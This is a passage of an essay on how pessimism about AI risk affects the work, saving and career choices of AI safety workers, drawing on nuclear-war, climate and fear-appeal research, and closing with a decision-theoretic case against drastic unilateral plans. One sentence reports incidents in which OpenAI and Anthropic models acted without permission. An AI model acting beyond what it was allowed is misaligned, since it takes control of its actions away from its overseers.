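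Even if she is right, an advantage that depends on the conditions of a laboratory task is a poor reason to trust anyone's view of AI. Beck disagreed with depressive realism and thought that depressed people ignore good news. So Beth can't offer her despair as evidence that she sees clearly, and her colleagues should evaluate her arguments rather than dismiss them because she is depressed.

### From exams and anagrams to AI risk

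A student in the button experiment can work out how much control she has by pressing the button 20 times, leaving it alone 20 times and comparing how often the light comes on. An AI risk worker can't make this kind of comparison, because she will never see how the world would have turned out without her.

Even for smaller goals, she often waits years to learn whether she has succeeded. Suppose each of her projects takes five years and has a 10% chance of working. In a 30-year career she would complete six, with a 53% chance that all of them fail. More than half of equally capable researchers would therefore never have a success, and many would wrongly conclude that they had no talent. A student who spent an hour on 20 anagrams, with the same chance of solving each, would have only a 12% chance of solving none.

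Experimenters also usually know whether their participants can succeed, so they can say with confidence that a student who sits through a noise she could stop is making a mistake. Nobody can say this with confidence about Beth, and if she is right that she can't succeed, following advice based on the experiments would mean going back to work for no reason.

Finally, participants in these studies mostly face failure alone, whereas people who work on AI risk face it with others. Abramson and colleagues point out that friends can protect people from hopelessness by suggesting kinder explanations for bad events. A campaigner whose friends all expect doom may instead hear them repeat the bleakest explanation. Her gloom can also spread. Even if it helps her prepare for a hearing, it might discourage the volunteers who have to listen to it. Studies that score each person separately miss this effect.

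## How people behaved who expected nuclear war or climate catastrophe

People who feared nuclear war, or who fear climate catastrophe, are a closer comparison for AI risk workers than a pupil whose despair of maths mostly harms her own grades. Like AI risk workers, they face a danger that threatens everyone and that no one person can remove.

### Living with a one in three chance of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that ordinary people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. That is almost the same as the mean p(doom)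 of 34% among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026.

Yet most of these people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it. About 77% wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals, but few wrote to a representative, signed a petition or gave money. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one in three chance of dying, believed she couldn't change the odds and went on with her normal life. Some respondents may not have meant their estimate very seriously, since it is easy to say "one in three" to a stranger on the telephone. Even so, a high p(doom) doesn't lead most people to activism or despair.

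What people believed they could do about the war seems to have mattered more:

| Group | Beliefs about nuclear war | Behaviour or attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Citizens can prevent it, but nobody will survive it | Campaigned, and thought about war often |
| Survivalists | Nobody can prevent it, but they can survive it | Built shelters and stored food, with little worry |
| Hedonists | It is likely | Thought it justified enjoying themselves now |
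| Altruistic fatalists | It is quite possible and nobody can prevent it | Thought they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, with little anxiety |

The activists resemble Anna, who expects the worst but thinks her work helps. The altruistic fatalists share Beth's belief that she can't change the outcome, but it didn't lead them to retreat into pleasure. The evidence on hedonists and fatalists is preliminary and concerns what people thought they should do, which may differ from what they did.

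The link between activism and a sense of influence is better established, but feeling influential may lead people to join campaigns, or campaigning may make them feel influential. Some of the people counted as activists had only written to Congress and donated a little, so they weren't much like someone who has spent ten years on AI safety.

Fiske refused to call the inactive majority irrational. If they were right that protest would achieve nothing, they had no reason to protest, and nobody knew whether they were right.

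In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effects of frightening people. Afterwards people felt more hopeless about nuclear war, including many who hadn't watched the film but had presumably seen the huge press coverage. Their opinions on arms control and their sense of political influence didn't change, and the White House and Congress received no flood of letters. Some people did call an antinuclear telephone number, mostly to ask for information, so feeling more hopeless didn't stop everyone from taking an interest. People went back to thinking about other things within a few weeks.

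Most of this evidence is about forty years old, and later research has added less than one might expect. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 articles for *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* and found 256 studies of how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. They describe the field as still scattered, with many one-off studies.

### Whether fear of war made people save less

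People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 4% chance of nuclear war each year, and that her savings would be worthless after one. By her estimate, she has a 66% chance of being able to use her money in ten years. Her bank would have to pay about four percentage points more interest a year to make saving as attractive as it would be without that risk.

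Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether Americans saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving. One measure was the "doomsday clock", which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. With every measure he tried, private saving was lower when the threat was greater, and the effect was large.

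Slemrod didn't consider this conclusive. The editors had moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, and inflation, taxes, pensions and much else also changed over those years. Two things that move slowly over a few decades can easily appear linked. In *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, Russett and colleagues (1994) used surveys of public expectations as well as the clock. They found that fear of war reduced saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

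In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), Slemrod compared nineteen countries. The private saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in the share of the population that thought a world war likely. This difference seems too large for fear alone to explain. Between 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war within ten years fell from 52% to 29%. If the same ratio held over time, Americans' saving rate should have risen by more than nine points, but households saved a slightly smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other influences may have hidden the effect of falling fear, but countries also differ in many ways that affect both saving and worry.

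The most useful evidence compares individuals. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. This remained true after accounting for many economic and psychological differences between people.

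Fear of war might still not be the cause. Someone who has never planned ahead may say that the world could end anyway to excuse having no savings. Money trouble could also make people gloomier about everything. Between the two surveys, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession, so fear of war and pressure on household budgets may have risen together.

If the effect is real, pessimism can change people's private choices even when they aren't hopeless. A person's reason to save depends on how likely disaster is, not on whether she can help prevent it. Anna and Beth would therefore have the same reason to save less, and some AI risk workers do say they have stopped saving for retirement. But spending a few more dollars out of every hundred is a very mild hedonic retreat, and people can do it without working any less.

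### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Unlike a survey, an experiment can separate the effect of gloom from the traits of the people who feel it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to twelve groups. Eleven groups did exercises that experts thought might encourage action on climate change, while the control group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

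One of the eleven exercises was deliberately gloomy. People saw pictures and read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and melting glaciers was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

Everyone then answered questions about climate change and climate policy, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could stop whenever they liked, and about half finished all eight pages.

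| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is a serious threat | No fall on average, and any rise was smaller than the 2.3 points (out of 100) that the best message achieved |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people who had doubted climate change |
| Willingness to share the fact | 12.1% higher, the largest rise from any message |
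| Trees planted | Fewer |

People on both sides of the argument over gloomy messages could cite these results. The messages made people more willing to spread the word, which takes a few seconds, but less willing to do a tedious task that helped.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that frightened people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such a large problem, which would be a case of learned helplessness. They also suggest that people may have run out of patience by the end of the survey, because the exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. Two of those exercises, an invitation to work together and a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, weren't especially gloomy, which makes helplessness less convincing as the whole explanation. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the eleven seemed to increase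 planting. The gloomy message wasn't one of them, so it may have had some discouraging effect of its own.

The difference between sharing and planting could matter for AI risk. If a frightening campaign made 1,000 full-time AI risk workers 2% less productive, the field would lose 800 hours of skilled work a week, assuming each works 40 hours. The campaign would have to persuade 800 members of the public to give an hour a week each to replace them, and most of those people couldn't do the same work. But if the main obstacle is that politicians haven't heard of the danger, a lot of sharing might be worth more than 800 hours of research.

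The 2% is invented, because nobody has run this experiment on people who work full time on a danger. They have usually heard the frightening facts many times already, and one more gloomy page may not affect them. The participants in the climate experiment spent about fifteen minutes on the whole survey. The message they read also described how bad things were without saying that nothing could help, so the experiment tests pessimism better than it tests hopelessness.

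In a related study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. Ladish and Yudkowsky disagree about which slogan will keep people working, and these results are a good reason for both to be modest about their predictions.

### Different kinds of hope and doubt

Adam Mayer and Keith Smith reported in 2019 that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. One would expect this of hopeless people, but not all doubt about the future has this effect.

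In the same year, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues surveyed Americans who believed that climate change was happening, and separated two kinds of hope from two kinds of doubt. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives examples of the statements they used:

| | Example | People who agreed were |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | More politically engaged |
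| False hope | There is no need to worry, because nature will take care of it | Less politically engaged |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | More politically engaged |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect climate change, because you can't fight Mother Nature | Less politically engaged |

Hope and doubt could therefore each accompany more engagement or less. People with false hope and people with fatalistic doubt expect opposite outcomes, but both think human effort does not matter. In AI safety, someone who is sure that alignment will be easy may do as little as someone who is sure it is impossible.

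The survey also suggests that constructive hope and constructive doubt may work well together. A person with both thinks people could still solve the problem but aren't doing enough about it. Yudkowsky and Ladish would probably both accept that description, though Yudkowsky would insist that the chance of success is very small.

The fatalistic statements don't describe Beth very well. Someone who says you can't fight Mother Nature may doubt that people cause climate change. Beth thinks people are causing the danger from AI and could in principle stop, but that her own work won't make them. The survey also measured hope, doubt and engagement at a single point in time, so it can't show that a change in hope would change what people do. Experiments that try to raise people's hope about the climate have given some inconclusive evidence that this makes them more active.

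### Fear and something to do about it

Fiske concluded from the nuclear research that anyone who frightens people should also give them an action they can take and believe will work. Health researchers have studied this idea in much more detail, because they often want to scare people into quitting smoking or getting vaccinated.

The best-known theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains, people who hear about a serious threat respond in one of two ways. If they think an action would work and that they could carry it out, they try to control the danger, for example by booking a vaccination. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding the warning is exaggerated. An AI researcher may likewise feel hopeless about the problem or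 about her own ability.

The evidence is poor for the theory's prediction that frightening people without giving them an effective action will achieve little and might backfire. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that also described an effective action worked better, but those without one still helped, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

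Other researchers are much more skeptical of fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics such as Gerjo Kok argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. The dispute continues partly because researchers often measure what people say they will do rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies checked who actually got vaccinated. That study compared frightening and non-frightening versions of a flipchart about tetanus and found no difference in vaccination.

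Telling people about their own part in a problem isn't enough either. Many environmental organisations encourage people to calculate their carbon footprints. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of messages about climate change, found that this didn't change what people did.

People who warn about AI have good reason to suggest something useful that their listeners can do, but they needn't stay silent until they have found it. For a member of the public, calling a representative about a particular bill might be enough.

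A doctor can recommend a tetanus vaccine because she knows it works, but nobody can offer an AI researcher anything nearly as reliable. A mentor who wants to keep a frightened student in the field may be tempted to exaggerate what a project can achieve. The student might then feel better and work harder, but on something comfortable rather than useful. The mentor could instead describe a project that has a 2% chance of helping, admit that it is the best she can think of, and suggest a first experiment for Monday. Health researchers have had little reason to test whether such an offer would keep people working, because they rarely recommend anything so unlikely to help.

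## What pessimistic AI risk workers have done

AI risk workers have described their morale in a few small surveys and many forum posts, and some have made well-documented decisions because they expect disaster. This evidence is weaker than a good experiment, but it is about AI risk workers themselves.

### Surveys of morale

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI risk, animal welfare and other problems they consider especially important. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of the respondents, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

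With around 80 answers, the 29% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction by chance alone. Who chose to answer matters even more. Greenberg gave no response rate, but if, for example, 300 people had seen the survey and none of the 220 who didn't answer felt hopeless or depressed, the true share would be 8%. The true share could also be higher than 29%, if the most discouraged people felt unable to fill in the survey.

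Hopelessness was far from the most common complaint: 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilty. These are mostly problems of people who work too much. Someone who thinks her work has no effect, as Beth does, has little reason to feel guilty about resting.

Some respondents said they became less anxious once they started working on the problem. A couple said hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems until they began the work, and complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved. Their improvement fits the rat experiments, in which having some control prevented passivity, although people whom the work didn't help may have left before the survey. However, therapists who treat people in the field had told Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, that some of their clients become hopeless as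 they discover that the problem is harder than they thought.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers surveyed in 2024. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, recruited them through posts on two forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered most of the plausible approaches. They were doing alignment research despite these doubts, which can make sense if a researcher considers her own project an exception.

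People also get discouraged for ordinary reasons. An organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people who worked in AI safety or wanted to, listed 15 obstacles based on their answers, then asked 37 people to rate them. The worst were a shortage of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors. None of the 15 was a belief that the work is futile. But these people were still trying to enter or stay in the field, so the organiser probably missed anyone who had already decided the work was pointless.

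Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares how hopeless AI risk workers feel with what they then do. A useful survey would ask people how much they think their work changes the outcome, ask them a year later what they had been working on, and follow up with those who had quit.

### People who cut back

A 2024 comment on LessWrong gives the clearest account of withdrawal. A reader with a p(doom) of 5% had asked what people above 50% were doing about it, since that seemed high enough for drastic action. A software engineer replied that theirs was about 90% within 20 years, though they didn't claim even one digit of accuracy. Asked about drastic action, the engineer said they had become depressed enough to be unwilling to take another job as stressful as their last one. They didn't want to be that miserable if there were only a few years left.

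The engineer didn't think this was very rational. They wrote that it would be more dignified to earn a lot of money and give it to the organisation most likely to stop or delay AI, but they couldn't say which one that was. Later in the same exchange, they put most of their hope in governments acting in time. So they still thought humanity might survive, and not knowing where to donate may have discouraged them as much as the odds of survival did. The depression may also have come first and made both the job and the future look worse.

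Two leaders of the field told Matteo Wong, for his Atlantic article *The AI doomers are getting doomier*, that they weren't saving for retirement. Soares said he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on his savings, if people were still around. He might therefore see little point in saving even if AI went well.

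Both men were still running organisations that try to prevent the catastrophe. Having no retirement savings is a sign of pessimism but weak evidence of whether someone has given up.

Burnout can drive people who are still hopeful out of the field. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a well-connected person who arrived at a summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety. They soon burned out, moved back toward a more conventional career and dropped some of the AI safety work they were already doing. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people there talked about AI over lunch, at home and at parties.

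A senior programme manager suggested that burnout is common in the field even among people who don't work very long hours. When the stakes are so high, there is always another reason to keep working. If that is right, some people leave because they believe their work matters enormously, which is nearly the opposite of Beth's view. A manager who wants to keep them should probably make sure they stop work at a reasonable hour rather than argue with them about the odds.

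Mrinank Sharma's departure looks more like a retreat. Pring (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"* that Sharma left his job as a safety researcher at Anthropic in February and planned to study poetry. He might want to enjoy the time he thinks is left, but people also turn to poetry because they have had enough of a demanding job. And someone who believes that the world is in peril may still think that people can save it. None of the people in this section, including Sharma, is a clear case of hedonic retreat.

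### Searching where the light is good

People can also retreat without leaving the field, by choosing comfortable work. In 2022 Yudkowsky repeated his 2021 charge that most of the field does this. He added that such work is enough to get funding, so the field seems to be making progress while the problems that would kill everyone remain out of reach.

Soares made the argument in more detail a month later. He thinks the central difficulty will come when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to a much wider range of tasks but its good behaviour doesn't. A method that keeps today's chatbots polite might fail at that point. He went through other researchers' plans one by one and argued that most don't address this problem.

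In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there than where he dropped them. He thinks researchers often start on the hard problem, find it painful, and drift toward something easier that gives them results.

AE Studio's survey gives this some support. The researchers surveyed were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and less enthusiastic about theoretical work. AE Studio suspected they favour the popular topics because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. But AE Studio, which itself pursues neglected approaches, was guessing at their motives. The researchers may simply think interpretability and testing are the most likely to help.

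Even if the critics are right about what researchers choose, despair may have little influence on those choices, because papers, funding and prestige attract optimists too.

Defenders of easier work reply that people learn to solve hard problems by solving easier ones, and that small projects sometimes turn out to matter. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose between two short video clips of its movements. The same method later helped turn language models into useful assistants, though it must have seemed remote from superintelligence at the time. Critics answer that the method made AI more profitable and sped up the race to build it, without making a superintelligence any safer.

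The drunk's strategy can also be sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the dark. If he searches the right place for an hour, he has a 90% chance of finding them under the lamp but only a 10% chance in the dark.

| | Chance of finding the keys under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 18% | 8% |
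| Second hour, if he spent the first under the lamp and found nothing | 2% | 10% |

He should start under the lamp and then move. Much of the dispute is about the 20% figure. If the keys are certainly in the dark, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes about alignment, even the first hour under the lamp is wasted. But whatever the starting odds, someone still searching there after several hours is probably staying because it's easier to see.

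A few checks may help a researcher tell whether she is choosing a topic out of good judgement or because it is comfortable. Before starting, she can write down what result would make her leave the topic, and if that result occurs, check whether she left. She can also ask herself whether she would choose the same project if she couldn't publish it. And she can explain to a critic how success would make a far more capable AI safer. If her explanation relies on somebody else solving the hardest part, she can find out whether anyone is working on it.

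She can learn very little from whether she enjoys the project, since people often enjoy what they are good at. Her career stage matters more, because the same small project might be excellent training for a student but a retreat for someone who finished training five years ago.

### Pessimists who changed course

MIRI had good reason to despair of its own research. In December 2020 Soares admitted that the programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, or at least to build the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project.

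Bourgon gave two reasons, that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that it had become more hopeful about persuading people. In 2023 the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

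MIRI's leaders were comparing small chances, as Anna would. But they had good news about policy as well as bad news about research, so their example can't show what people do when all the news is bad.

One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that it would achieve more in the next few years by influencing the AI companies than by seeking new laws. A reader feared that MIRI would fail at politics while discouraging people from technical work. Many leaders in the field now seem closer to MIRI's view. In the February 2026 survey, they could each choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research. But some of them may just think technical research already gets enough money.

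Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an AI model. By resigning, he stopped contributing to what he thinks might cause a catastrophe, whereas a safety researcher who quits takes effort away from preventing one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, which makes his resignation easier to mistake for giving up.

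He also tried to get other people to act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him asking researchers at his own and other companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The appeal suggests he was not hopeless, since a hopeless person would have no reason to make it.

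Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could also lose money if people take his warning seriously. The sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, though it can't show that he is right. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

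Two of his colleagues shared his fear and stayed. Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems and can only nudge them toward better behaviour. He added that the most senior employees are the most worried.

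So p(doom) doesn't explain who left and who stayed. Their jobs may explain more. Hubinger and Marks work on safety and can believe that the danger would grow if they left. Coxon would find that much harder to believe about pretraining. Staff may also stay for the money. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Nolan reports that it might be worth nearly $2 trillion. An employee who could lose a lot of money by leaving has reason to be suspicious if arguments for staying come to her easily.

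Other employees protested without resigning. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people signed at first. By September, over 1,300 had signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the signers may be less committed than Coxon. It is also unclear from the number of signatures how likely they think doom is, or how many of their colleagues refused to sign. But people who thought the outcome was settled would have little reason to ask a government for help. A joint letter also suits people who doubt that they can achieve anything alone, because each can see that more than a thousand others are willing to act.

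Nolan reports that, partly because of the growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

### Those who left quietly

People who resign in public or write about their despair at least have the energy to do so. A policy analyst who loses hope, stops applying for grants and takes a job in insurance may leave no trace. Missing such people could badly distort survey results.

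Suppose 100 people work in the field and 20 of them are hopeless. Within a year, half of the hopeless people leave, along with a tenth of the others. A survey at the end of the year would reach at most 82 people. Only 10 of them (12%) would be hopeless, and all 10 would still be working. Hopelessness would seem rare and harmless, even though it had made people five times as likely to quit.

Figures from training programmes don't show why people leave AI safety. MATS reports that about 80% of its former participants are still in the field, but some of the others probably couldn't find a job. In one group of 18 that MATS followed, about 17% were unemployed five months after their extended funding ended. Programmes also tend to count people when they find a job, so someone who leaves unhappily six months later can still look like a success.

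Public accounts could also make despair seem more common than it is. People who leave for a better salary or a partner's new job rarely write about it, and even Worley, who did write about giving up an ambition, gave mostly ordinary reasons. Training programmes already have the names of their former participants, so they could ask those who left why, and whether they had thought their work was making any difference.

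## When poor odds justify a risky or unilateral plan

The threshold model that favours bold plans assumes that all failures are equally bad, that there is only one decision-maker and that she knows the odds. None of these assumptions holds for AI risk. Far fewer bold plans are worth trying without them, though some still are.

### If failure makes things worse

A failed plan can ruin chances that people would otherwise have had, for example by starting a war. Let p be humanity's chance of survival if nobody tries the plan, and s the chance that the plan secures survival. If the plan fails, it destroys a share d of the chance that was left. With the plan, humanity's chance of survival is therefore s + (1 − s) × p(1 − d). This is greater than p only if

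s > pd / (1 − p(1 − d))

The table gives the lowest value of s at which a plan breaks even:

| Present chance of survival (p) | Failure destroys 10% of it | Failure destroys 50% of it | Failure destroys all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 17.6% | 30% |
| 75% | 23% | 60% | 75% |

A plan whose failure would destroy everything is justified only if its chance of saving the world is higher than the world's chance of surviving without it. If failure would do no harm, any chance of success is enough.

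A pessimist who puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% should accept a plan that has a 2% chance of success and halves the existing chance if it fails. By her estimate, the plan raises the chance of survival to 2.5%. But if the true chance was 30%, the plan lowers it to 16.7%, which means about 1.1 billion more deaths on average, even though she meant well and her arithmetic was correct.

Her more hopeful colleagues could also be wrong. If p is 1% and they stop her, humanity's chance of survival is about 1.5 percentage points lower, which amounts to 120 million lives on average. That would be terrible, but the opposite mistake is about nine times as bad. So if she thinks the true figure is either 1% or 30%, she should be at least 90% sure that it is 1% before she goes ahead. Since the leaders surveyed in February 2026 put the risk anywhere from 5% to 95%, it's hard to see how anyone could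 be that sure.

### If many groups could act

Imagine that 20 groups could each carry out the same harmful plan. Each studies it honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased, because the group most optimistic about the plan decides for the rest. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

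A possible example from Bostrom and colleagues is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he did harm, but his position was much like that of someone who wants to rush out a drastic plan because a reckless AI company is close to superintelligence.

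The 64% is too high if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all read the same forums. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 5%, but a group would then learn nothing by asking the other 19.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Groups that can't talk to each other can discount their own estimates, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, by asking what the plan is probably worth if no other group likes it. In one version of their model, if only one group could act, it should go ahead whenever the plan seems better than doing nothing. If four groups could act, each should go ahead only if the plan seems better by at least one standard deviation of the error in its estimates.

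This reasoning has a strange consequence, which *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through. Suppose each of five groups is right about such plans 75% of the time, and half of all such plans are good. One group likes a plan and the other four have rejected it. The chance that the plan is good is then only 1 in 28, so the group should hold back. But if every group reasons like this, all five will hold back whatever they think of the plan, and their silence no longer tells anyone anything. The solution is for each group that likes the plan to act only some of the time. With 15 groups it should act about 14.5% of the time, which gives these results:

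| How the 15 groups decide | Chance that a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each group that likes the plan acts 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting is much better than even very careful solitary reasoning, but that doesn't settle who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three groups able to act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. It may then be fairer to count everyone affected, which for AI means the whole world. A group that can't hold a vote can at least ask itself how one would go, or follow the law. If the likely vote or the law is against its plan, the group can still believe the plan is good, but it has to refrain from carrying it out.

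People seem to act alone too readily. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Each participant could make an event happen for a whole group, whose members had the same goals but different information. Participants often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Fear of being solely to blame for a bad result held some of them back, especially when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is mildly reassuring about the most drastic AI plans, which few groups could carry out. But someone who expects everyone to die anyway may not feel much of that fear.

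### Whether deference would stop good acts too

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. They suspect that people remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures.

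*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and a natural tendency to conform already make people defer too much, and that they don't need another reason to.

This is a good objection to deferring on everything. The unilateralist's curse also depends on everyone involved trying to do good. One commenter pointed out that many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, an employee who wants to warn the public about an AI model doesn't need to give weight to the opposition of executives who would lose money if she spoke out.

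But these examples give little support to the most drastic plans against AI. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands and then stopped. Ellsberg gave the public information and let them decide about the war. A group that destroys its rivals' computers makes the decision for everyone, and it may be impossible to undo.

Armstrong (2016) makes a similar distinction in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if it might have side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, which is often true of rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

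The curse can also affect people who block plans. If a treaty needs every major power to ratify it, the most pessimistic government can stop it. Similarly, if a compromise bill can't pass without a campaigner's support, and she alone thinks it is worse than nothing, she should suspect that she is being too pessimistic.

### If the plan looks better than it is

The first two problems assume that people can estimate a plan's effects without bias. Even with unbiased estimates, the plan they choose will probably disappoint them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, because a favourable error in that estimate is part of the reason they chose it. In their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly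 zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

Estimates of a plan's value are especially misleading when someone compares a speculative plan with an ordinary one. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. All 30 had true effects from the same range, but half were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large. The evaluator picked a speculative project 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. It would have saved nearly twice as many lives by picking the ordinary project with the highest estimate.

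Smith and Winkler's correction shrinks each estimate towards what one would have expected before studying the plan. The share of the estimate to keep is 1 / (1 + r²), where r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true effects. In titotal's example, r is 0.5 for the ordinary projects and 2 for the speculative ones, so the evaluator should keep 80% of an ordinary estimate and 20% of a speculative one. A speculative project therefore has to look four times as good as an ordinary one to be an equally good choice.

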